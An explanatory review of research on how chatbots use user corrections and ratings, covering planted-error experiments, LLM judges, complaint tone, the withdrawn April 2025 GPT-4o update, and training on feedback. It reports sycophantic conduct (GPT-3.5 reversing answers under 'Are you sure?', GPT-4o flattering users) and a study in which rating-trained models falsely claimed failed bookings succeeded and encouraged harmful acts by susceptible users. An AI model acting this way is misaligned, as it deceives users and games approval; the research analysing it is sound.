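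A chatbot developer could do the same by dividing the number of positive reactions by the number of all answers, including those that got no reaction. This could help reveal errors that users noticed but did not report, as long as the groups being compared are about equally likely to praise a good answer. It would do little to reveal errors that users did not notice. A buyer can usually tell when an item arrives broken, but someone who reads a false date for a medieval battle may not notice the mistake and may react positively to the answer.

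In the two-topic example, even a perfect version of this remedy would rank the topics in the wrong order. If the developer learned of every error that users noticed, it would count 50 in history and 80 in spreadsheets. To find the errors users missed, someone has to check answers that nobody complained about. If experts checked 100 random answers on each topic, they could expect to find about 20 errors in history and 10 in spreadsheets, which is the right order.

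The developer could then use the check to interpret later complaints. In the example, users made 25 complaints for 200 history errors, or one for every eight, compared with two for every five spreadsheet errors. If they made 30 complaints about history in a later month, the developer could estimate about 240 errors. The estimate would hold only while users noticed and reported errors at the same rate, so the experts would need to repeat the check whenever the chatbot or its users changed.

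## What a model does with a correction: information, tone and mistaken users

A model may not fix an error even after a user reports it. GPT-3.5 needed three corrections to get the facts of the Nancy B. case right. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also drew up the five types of feedback, measured how much a correction has to contain. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they planted errors in good answers and gave a model different amounts of help in repairing them.

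### Planted errors and three levels of help

The experiment began with 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems, mathematics questions and logic puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model answered them, and the researchers assumed its answers were right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then introduced an error into each answer with one small change. It swapped a cause and its effect, left out a vital detail, replaced a name or number with a similar one, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

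Gemini made all four kinds of change to each answer, which produced 2,000 flawed answers. Annotators checked 64 of them and judged 92% to be clearly wrong. Only 59% of the changes to creative writing did real damage, so the main results leave out creative writing requests.

For each flawed answer, Gemini also wrote three short messages from an imaginary user. One only rejected the answer ("Nope."), one pointed to the problem ("Are you sure about X?"), and one gave the solution ("Wait, X is actually Y."). Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, then revised the flawed answers with one of these messages or with none. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the planted error was gone, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa 0.81). The table shows the share of errors that each model repaired.

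| What the user's message contained | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped both models. Compared with no message, the full solution cut the share of errors Gemini missed by about two-thirds, from 13.7% to 4.4%, and the share Qwen missed by a similar proportion, from 50.8% to 19.2%. Qwen, the small model, gained more in percentage points only because it had more errors left to repair. A bare rejection removed about a quarter of Gemini's misses and a fifth of Qwen's. On these figures, a specific correction is still useful to a stronger model, although it is needed less often.

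The researchers told the model to revise its answer every time, and when there was no feedback they told it to look for gaps and inaccuracies. In an ordinary chat, a user who says nothing usually gets no revision at all. The rise from 86.3% with no message to 89.7% with "Wrong" therefore understates what a user gains by typing that word. The 86.3% figure also suggests that developers could repair many such errors by having a model reread its own answers. These errors may have been unusually easy for Gemini to fix, though, since the same model had planted them.

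Even when the message contained the solution, Qwen failed about one time in five. It either didn't apply the correction properly or damaged something else, much as GPT-3.5 did after the second Nancy B. correction.

The exact percentages are less certain than the order. The researchers tested each of the two weaker messages on only 400 of the 2,000 answers, and the paper reports some results inconsistently. In one place it gives Qwen's rates as 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the solution. An appendix gives Gemini's as 81.7% with no message, 84.9% with a rejection and 90.9% when the message identified the problem.

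In one exception in the appendix, a bare rejection lowered Gemini's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6% when the planted error was a swapped cause and effect. The comparison used about 100 answers, so the drop could be chance. Withholding the answer could also have caused it, because a model told only that something is wrong may change a part that was right.

### Corrections from real users

A planted error has a definite solution, but real users often complain about something that isn't an error. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given the chatbot useful information, but the first recipe wasn't wrong. If a developer trained the model on that complaint, it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone.

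To remove such cases, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took feedback from a collection of real conversations and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each piece would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. 47.9% passed, so over half of the negative feedback in these logs reflects what one user wanted more than the quality of the answer. A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions, agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7%, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

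In a repeat of the revision experiment with 1,000 real cases, Gemini's revisions dealt with the user's complaint 70% of the time when the prompt left the complaint out and 89% when the prompt included it. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

These gains look as large as those in the first experiment, but the evidence is weaker. When annotators checked a sample, their agreement with the automatic scoring was not far above chance (kappa = 0.24). The scoring was also based partly on whether the revision did what the user wanted, so a model that had read the complaint had an advantage. If the user had only written "That's incorrect", the scoring model had no solution to compare the revision with. The researchers accept that their results on real feedback are an approximation.

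### Rewriting a bad reply or starting again

An earlier experiment with real complaints had less favorable results for feedback. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in response to the complaint with new ones it wrote from the request alone.

In conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the rewritten reply beat the fresh one in 48% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, and in only 19% when it was not. For WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%.

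The pasta recipe helps to explain the lower figures. A reward model given only a request for a recipe has no basis for scoring a vegan one higher, and may score it lower for leaving out the cheese. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out personal wishes, so some of the rewritten replies were probably worse answers to the original request. That can't explain the 48% and 44%, because in those comparisons the reward model's input included what the user had asked for.

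The failed reply may itself have made the revision worse. Most of the LMSYS replies came from Vicuna-13B, an early open model, and those in WildChat came from 2023 versions of GPT. A model that revises a poor draft may keep its structure and some of its faults, while one that starts again has no draft to carry them over from. The 2026 experiment avoids this problem because both of its revisions started from the same flawed draft. It therefore isolates the effect of the user's message better, but it doesn't show whether a developer should revise a bad reply or discard it.

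Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replies of one kind or the other, and used GPT-4 to grade the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for it. WildBench has longer requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. The table gives the average score over five training runs. Higher is better, and the two benchmarks use different scales.

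| Training chats and model | MT-Bench, fresh replies | MT-Bench, rewritten with feedback | WildBench, fresh replies | WildBench, rewritten with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest the results differ because WildBench requests, which are on average more than five times as long as those in MT-Bench, spell out what the user wants. Training on rewritten replies teaches a model to guess at wishes the user has not expressed, which may help with a vague question but interferes with detailed instructions.

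The researchers also tested whether complaints at least help identify the requests a model most needs to practise. They trained models on fresh replies to either requests that had drawn complaints or random requests. Compared with random requests, those that had drawn complaints led to a higher MT-Bench score for Vicuna, a lower one for Mistral, and no better WildBench score for either. Most of the improvement in these experiments came from copying a stronger model. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to around 6 with either set of GPT-4o-mini's replies.

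### Can a language model tell which reply fixed the error?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think feedback looked unhelpful because of how researchers had measured its effect. Many studies rely on an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two replies. If the judge misses the errors that users point out, its choices won't show when feedback has helped fix them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the revisions that Gemini 3 Flash made with and without the user's message. For the planted errors, it chose the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. Choosing the revision without feedback may be justified, because Flash usually fixed the error either way and that revision might have been better in other respects.

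The clearest test of the judge was the 205 cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. The judge chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of these cases and the answer that was still wrong in 39.0%. In 215 similar cases from real conversations, it chose the revision scored as better only 34.0% of the time. The first result is more convincing because the researchers knew what the error was. The second depends on scores that human annotators often disagreed with, so some of the revisions the judge rejected may have been no better.

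The paper's title claims that language models can't detect what users tell them, which goes too far. In a separate check, the judge compared the flawed answers with the originals, which were identical except for the planted error, and chose the original about 98% of the time. Its failures there are too few to account for the 93 planted-error cases in which it did not pick the repaired answer. The judge could evidently see many of these errors when nothing else differed, but after two separate revisions the answers differed in many ways, and the error no longer decided its choice.

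Revisions made without feedback were more likely to change an answer's tone, length or layout, while those with feedback were more likely to change its content. The researchers also had Flash revise the answers that were still wrong, both with and without the user's message. In 123 cases, only the second revision with feedback fixed the error, but the judge preferred it just 34.2% of the time.

A judge's accuracy depends on whose work it is judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right revision in 80.8% of the cases where Qwen had needed feedback to repair the error. In a smaller trial with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it was right 95.2% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model has trouble judging what it would have trouble fixing. As evidence, they had Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Flash was right in 87.7% of the cases where Flash itself had repaired the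 error without help, and in 72.2% of those where it had needed the user's message. The difference fits their argument, but even the lower figure is well above chance.

This may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, but it can't yet account for the training results. The same GPT-4 judge, with the same instructions, gave feedback-trained models higher marks on MT-Bench and lower marks on WildBench. A uniform bias against feedback would have lowered both. The bias might be stronger on harder questions, as the 2026 paper's argument implies, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and only say they expect their findings to carry over. A better test would use questions that need no judge, such as programming tasks scored by whether the code passes a set of tests.

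Until someone runs that test, developers have reason to be careful with LLM judges. A company that used one to choose training examples could discard the replies in which the user's correction made the most difference.

### Does tone make a difference?

Searchable, a British company that analyses how brands appear in chatbots' answers, has compared complaints with and without swearing. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* reports that the company's data cover more than 8 million messages that a panel of American volunteers sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. A third of the users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot at least once. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* quotes company figures showing that chatbots had resolved 41% of complaints without swearing and 31% of those with it by the end of the conversation.

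"No, the capital is Canberra" and "Isn't it Canberra?" would both count as plain, so this comparison doesn't separate direct corrections from softened ones. Most of the rude messages also weren't about facts. Tom's Guide reports that wrong answers prompted 18% of them, while 19% followed a failure to carry out instructions.

The numbers are also somewhat unclear. In the passage that TechRadar quotes, 35% of complaints with swearing were not fixed by the end, against 24% of plain ones. That leaves about a third of the complaints in each group unaccounted for. TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* gives the same two percentages for a different result, that chatbots fixed 35% of plain complaints and 24% of those with swearing in their next reply. The match could be a coincidence, but one version may be a mix-up. Plain complaints do better in both.

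Swearing may not have caused the difference, because people don't swear at random. A user is more likely to swear on the fourth attempt than on the first, and a problem still unsolved after three attempts is probably harder. Some users were also asking for things they were never going to get. *Каждый третий пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, reports that 8% of abusive messages came straight after a refusal or a lecture about safety, often over images of real people. But refusals can't explain the whole gap. If 8% of the complaints with swearing followed refusals and none of those succeeded, leaving them out would raise the success rate only from 31% to about 34%.

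Rude messages may contain less information. An insult tells the chatbot about as much as "Wrong", which was the least useful kind of correction in the experiment with planted errors. Searchable found that successful repairs took about the same number of replies in both groups, but this doesn't settle the question because it leaves out complaints that were never resolved. When a TechRadar journalist told Claude that she hated it, Claude replied that if it had got something wrong, it would "rather hear the specifics". GPT-3.5 asked the hymn user for specifics only after four rejections.

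Separating the effects of tone and information requires corrections that differ in only one of them. One of the planted errors was a recommendation to handle a table of data with the software library numpy, when the right one was pandas. These invented replies show the combinations of tone and information that a full comparison would need.

| Information | Flat | Softened |
|---|---|---|
| That something is wrong | "Wrong." | "Hmm, is that right?" |
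| What is wrong | "That's the wrong library." | "Are you sure about the library?" |
| How to fix it | "It's pandas, not numpy." | "Isn't it pandas, not numpy?" |

The 2026 experiment compared the rows of this table, but tone also varied between them. The researchers' instructions to Gemini gave "Wrong" and "Nope" as examples of a bare rejection, and "Are you sure about X?" and "I think the location is wrong" were among the examples for the middle level. The middle level still led to more repairs, so bluntness didn't make up for missing information. The experiment can't show whether a flat correction works better than a hedged one that gives the same information.

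A small test by Pütz and Esposito comes closer, though it varied whether the user objected at all. They told GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The model replied as if the violin had broken. They then edited their next message several times to see how the reply changed.

In one version the user didn't object and only mentioned being left with small pieces of glass. GPT-3.5 switched to the bottle and gave advice about broken glass, without acknowledging that its answer had changed. In another the user wrote, "No, I did not mean that, the other thing broke", and again mentioned the glass. GPT-3.5 apologised and gave similar advice, but said that the bottle had been dropped, when it was the violin. It described the accident correctly when the user named both objects and said which one had broken. The objection prompted an apology, but GPT-3.5 corrected its account mostly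 because of the details. These were only a few exchanges with an obsolete model, and current models may be less sensitive to wording.

### When the user is wrong

In that experiment, all the messages about planted errors were true, so a model that accepted everything the user wrote would have done well. Real users are sometimes mistaken, and a model that defers to them will replace right answers with wrong ones. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

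A model can change its answer when a user merely asks whether it is sure. Pütz and Esposito asked GPT-3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-3.5 answered that it was not, because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is correct but concerns a different number. When they asked, "Are you sure?", it apologised and answered that 9791 was prime. When they asked, "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and returned to its first answer, with the same irrelevant multiplication.

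Neither question contained any information about the number. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the model had not settled on an answer and was following the direction that each question implied. People usually ask "Are you sure?" when they have doubts, so the question invites a retraction whether or not the answer was wrong. If the conversation had ended after the first "Are you sure?", it would have looked like a successful correction.

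This is one conversation with GPT-3.5, so it can't show how often current models behave this way. A chatbot that can run code could also settle this particular question by calculation. The difficulty remains for questions that a short program can't answer, and it may grow as models become more accurate. Let *e* be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, *h* the chance that a user objects to a wrong answer, and *f* the chance that a user mistakenly objects to a right one. The probability that the model is wrong, given that a user has objected, is

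P(wrong | objection) = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose that users object to 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models.

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Objections to wrong answers | 20 | 2 |
| Mistaken objections to right answers | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 53% | 9% |

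If the less accurate model conceded to every objection, it would abandon 20 wrong answers and 18 right ones. The more accurate model would abandon two wrong answers and about 20 right ones, even though its users were no more careless. People might object less often to a model they had learned to trust, whether its answers were right or wrong. But a developer can't assume that routinely conceding will do as little harm in a more accurate model as it did in a less accurate one.

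Ignoring objections would be no better. GPT-3.5 rejected the right title when the hymn user finally supplied it. A model has to work out which corrections to accept, and the information in them also helps with this. If a user writes "Are you sure?", the model can only recheck its answer. If the user writes "It isn't prime, it's 97 × 101", the model can multiply the numbers and see that the claim is false. "Isn't it 8758 not 11195?" gives it a catalogue number to look up. A specific correction can be useful even when the user is wrong, because it shows the model what to check and what the user has misunderstood.

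The user's confidence should matter little when the model can check the claim. The number 9791 is prime however firmly a user denies it, so the model should give the same answer to a flat denial as to a hesitant one.

Mistaken corrections can do more damage in training than in a single chat. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that 9791 is prime, a user tells it otherwise, and a developer has another model rewrite the reply to address the complaint. If the new reply repeats the user's mistake, training on it will teach the chatbot to give everyone the wrong answer, even when nobody has challenged it.

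The filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used was not designed to remove false corrections. It separates matters of fact from matters of taste, so a false claim about a prime number would still count as a matter of fact. They didn't instruct the filtering model to verify users' claims, though a capable model might notice some false ones anyway. The scoring of real feedback has a similar weakness, because a revision could pass by adopting the user's mistake. The scoring model was instructed to look for new errors, which would have caught some of these cases, but the paper does not report how many of the real users were wrong. Developers could have the rewriting model check each factual correction before using it. That would be straightforward for arithmetic and runnable code, but much harder for an obscure hymn or the facts of a Quebec court case.

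## ChatGPT's rating buttons and the withdrawn update of April 2025

With rating buttons, developers don't have to search for typed corrections, because each click rates a specific reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT trained partly on these ratings, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

### What a click records

If the user who asked about the asteroid Perdix had clicked thumbs-down instead of typing "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", the feedback would have left out both the faulty detail and the right number, as a reply of "Wrong" would. It wouldn't even have shown that the complaint was about a fact, since people also dislike replies for being too long or too formal.

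A click has no tone either, so nobody can mistake a politely softened complaint for a question. But it doesn't show how sure the user was. A thumbs-up is just as vague, because it could mean that the answer was right, looked right, or was pleasant to read.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) compared the buttons with what users typed next. The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They had GPT-5 label each exchange Good, Bad or Unknown, based on the satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, if there was one. Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was lowest for images and other media (1.7) and for technical help (2.7), where users can often see a failure for themselves. It was above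 seven for self-expression, where there is usually less to get wrong.

These labels are unreliable. On 149 test messages from WildChat, GPT-5's labels barely agreed with the majority of three human annotators (kappa 0.14, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.27). The annotators hardly agreed with one another either (0.20), though they couldn't see ChatGPT's reply, which made their task harder. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier, arguing that satisfaction is hard to infer from text alone.

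They then looked at about 60,000 replies that users had rated before sending another message. Only 14% of the ratings were thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be Good as Bad, but after a thumbs-down the two were about equally likely. Excluding Unknown messages, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 ratings:

| User's rating | Next message Good | Next message Bad |
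|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up (860) | 778 | 82 |
| Thumbs-down (140) | 70 | 70 |

More of the Bad messages followed a thumbs-up than a thumbs-down. Some of those that followed a thumbs-up are probably classifier mistakes, but people can also like a reply and object to part of it. The Unknown messages were split about evenly between the two ratings, so removing them properly would shrink the thumbs-down row by a larger proportion and increase the imbalance.

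The 86% of ratings that were positive may overstate how many replies were good. In the table, Good messages outnumber Bad ones by more than five to one, compared with three or four to one in ChatGPT conversations generally. This suggests that people are more likely to rate a reply when things are going well, just as eBay's buyers were more likely to leave a rating after a good purchase. The comparison of ratios is rough because it relies on the same weak classifier. The sample also leaves out everyone who clicked a button and then left, which annoyed users may be more likely to do.

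### How the update changed the training

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had already updated it five times since its launch in May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The April update reached all users by 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

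According to the post, OpenAI trains such an update on several reward signals at once. Each signal scores the model's replies on a different quality, such as whether they are correct, safe or helpful, or whether users like them. The result depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company does not say what that signal measured.

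A check can lose its effect in this way even if nobody alters it. Suppose a reply's total reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wU*

where *P* is the primary signal's score, *U* is the score based on user ratings, and *w* is the weight on ratings. A user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on *P* and 0.5 on *U*, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With no weight on ratings, the honest reply wins by 0.2. Once ratings have more than a third of the weight, the flattering reply wins, although the primary signal still prefers the honest one. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real formula may be more complicated.

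### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

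OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training on ratings had taught GPT-4o to win approval, the fault would look like an improvement in a test that measured approval. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than approval.

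By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### Explanations from OpenAI and from outside

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's dealings with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may earn a thumbs-up today but make the user trust the chatbot less next month. In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI described the reward signals in more detail, but called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It also said that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had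 no evidence of a broad effect.

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt that may have caused the behaviour, citing examples collected by the writers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick. OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt reduced much of the problem, but that doesn't prove the earlier prompt caused it, because instructions can restrain behaviour that came from training. OpenAI's account deserves more weight because the company knows what it changed, but no one outside it can check that account, and neither post says how much each change contributed.

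After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try models early. It kept using ratings, but its first post said it would revise how it collected and used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that users come to resent, but a user who never discovers that an answer is false could stay satisfied with it indefinitely.

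### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn if it were trained only to get good ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with KTO, a method that needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is what rating buttons provide. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of training, the new version held more conversations, and the ratings from those were used in the next round.

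In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The ratings rewarded the false claim because the users couldn't tell it was false.

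In another setting, which resembled therapy, simulated users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Real users would not all react like this, so the researchers made most of the simulated users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encourage them, while advising everyone else properly. In the basic version, those details suggested that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got the same result without telling the model this.

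The pattern would be hard to find in average figures. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to catch.

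This experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. It therefore shows how such ratings can affect a model during training, but not how many real people give them. The models also learned mainly from ratings, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with other signals. The models were small by current standards, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

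Evidence from real people is less extreme. Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update later made a product with hundreds of millions of users more sycophantic. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, but its remark about memory suggests one way this could happen, since a chatbot that remembers a user has more information for guessing what that user will approve of.

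### How missing criticism could favour flattery

If dissatisfied users seldom click thumbs-down, ratings will make a model look better than it is, but that alone does not favour flattering replies over honest ones. Suppose an honest reply satisfies 800 of the 1,000 users who receive it, a flattering reply satisfies 700 of another 1,000, and satisfied users click thumbs-up 5% of the time. The table shows the share of ratings that would be positive under three assumptions about how dissatisfied users behave.

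| How often dissatisfied users click thumbs-down | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for both replies | 80% | 70% |
| 1% for both replies | 95% | 92% |
| 5% for the honest reply, 1% for the flattering one | 80% | 92% |

In the second row, most of the criticism is missing, but the honest reply still scores higher. Its lead falls from ten points to three, so a developer could more easily overlook it or let another signal outweigh it. In the third row, the flattering reply scores higher even though it satisfied fewer people.

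The third row holds only if people complain less about flattery than about honesty. This is plausible, because someone the chatbot has just contradicted has reason to be annoyed, while someone who finds a compliment excessive may think it too harmless to report. Users who don't notice that a flattering answer is false would be even worse for the developer, because they would be counted as satisfied. A user who leaves a bad answer unrated out of politeness would have the same effect as one who didn't bother to click.

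The April update does not show that any of this happened. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it has not published ratings for honest and flattering replies. Even if every user rated every reply, ratings could still favour agreement because people like it. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models: one with the rating signal, one without it, and one with ratings from randomly chosen users asked to judge every reply. OpenAI does not report such a comparison in either of its posts.

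### Using flagged errors as a test

Developers can also use complaints to choose what to test. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported results on prompts from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, with identifying details removed. The new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full replies were 18% less likely to contain any error.

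This is a safer use of feedback than the April reward signal. The user's complaint only selects a question, and the score depends on whether the new answer is true, so flattery doesn't raise it. A mistaken complaint does little harm, because the question is still fair even if the original answer was right.

OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, citing its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. This probably means that each claim was 23% less likely to be false, since an accuracy rate already above 81% could not rise by 23% without passing 100%. The newsletter writer Karo Zieminski adds that full replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each one.

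If a reply contains *n* claims, each with a chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

P(any error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 claims and a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 64%. Cutting the error rate by 23%, to 3.85%, while adding five claims lowers that chance only to about 63%. The lower error rate helps a user who wants one date but hardly helps someone who needs a whole report to be right.

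The improvement was larger for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version that was ChatGPT's default for a time. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026).

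All these percentages may make the newer model look better than it is. Mowshowitz points out that a test built from an older model's failures should give any new model a small advantage. For example, two models might each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. On a test made up only of questions the first model got wrong, the second would get about 90% right, although it is no more accurate overall. Having the first model answer the questions again would reduce this advantage but might not remove it, since the first model would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

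The test also can't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. It leaves out errors that users missed, and may leave out softened corrections if OpenAI did not count them as flags. A new model could do well on the flagged questions while making more of the mistakes that users miss.

Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates from safety tests on deliberately difficult conversations do not represent average use. For a separate check, OpenAI took a broadly representative sample of conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the new replies broke its content rules or were deceptive. The same method could estimate how often replies contain factual errors, including in conversations where nobody complained, if the labelling system could recognise false statements that users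 had missed.

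## Training models on what users say next

OpenAI's test on flagged errors uses complaints only to choose questions. Three research groups have trained models on the complaints themselves. All three used conversations from WildChat, the collection Erdal studied, but each turned the user's next message into training data in a different way.

### Building preference pairs from complaints

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations in which the user wrote more than once. GPT-4o checked each message for nine signs, such as pointing out a factual error, asking for a revision or objecting to the style, and found at least one in 13,582 conversations (9%). Its labels agreed moderately with those of human annotators (kappa 0.50), about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

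GPT-4o then summarised what each dissatisfied user wanted, for example short and direct answers. It wrote a new reply to the request, using that summary as its instructions. Each new reply was paired with the one that had drawn the complaint and labelled as the preferred reply, which produced 20,281 preference pairs.

The researchers trained three small open models on the pairs. The models first learned to imitate the better replies, then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a request *x* with a better reply *y*⁺ and a worse reply *y*⁻, DPO adjusts the model to increase

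log σ( β [ log (π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pairs affect the model. Training increases how likely the better reply is relative to the worse one.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a set of requests from existing instruction collections. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each request and chose the better one, so the choice didn't use any user's reaction. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares replies to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The scores are win percentages, adjusted so that longer replies have no advantage.

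| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

The complaints may have contributed little to these gains. Training on GPT-4o's own choices improved the models almost as much, and improved Qwen 2 slightly more. The two training sets also contain different requests, so even the two-point leads could come from WildChat's requests being more useful for training. A fairer control would have had GPT-4o answer the same WildChat requests without the summaries.

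Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, as a judge, often failed to prefer replies that took account of the user's wishes until the researchers gave it those wishes as a checklist. Don-Yehiya and colleagues later found a similar weakness in a stronger judge. A checklist makes sense when the user has said what they want, but a reply like "Wrong" gives the judge almost nothing to check.

### Rewriting a reply with the user's help

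In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the model revise its own replies instead of copying a stronger model's. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% of them "re-attempts with feedback", meaning the user was still pursuing the same task and had added something that could improve the reply.

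This category is much broader than correction. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes saw it. Jin and colleagues treat the second question as feedback because it shows what the first answer could have included, but the user may simply have thought of another question.

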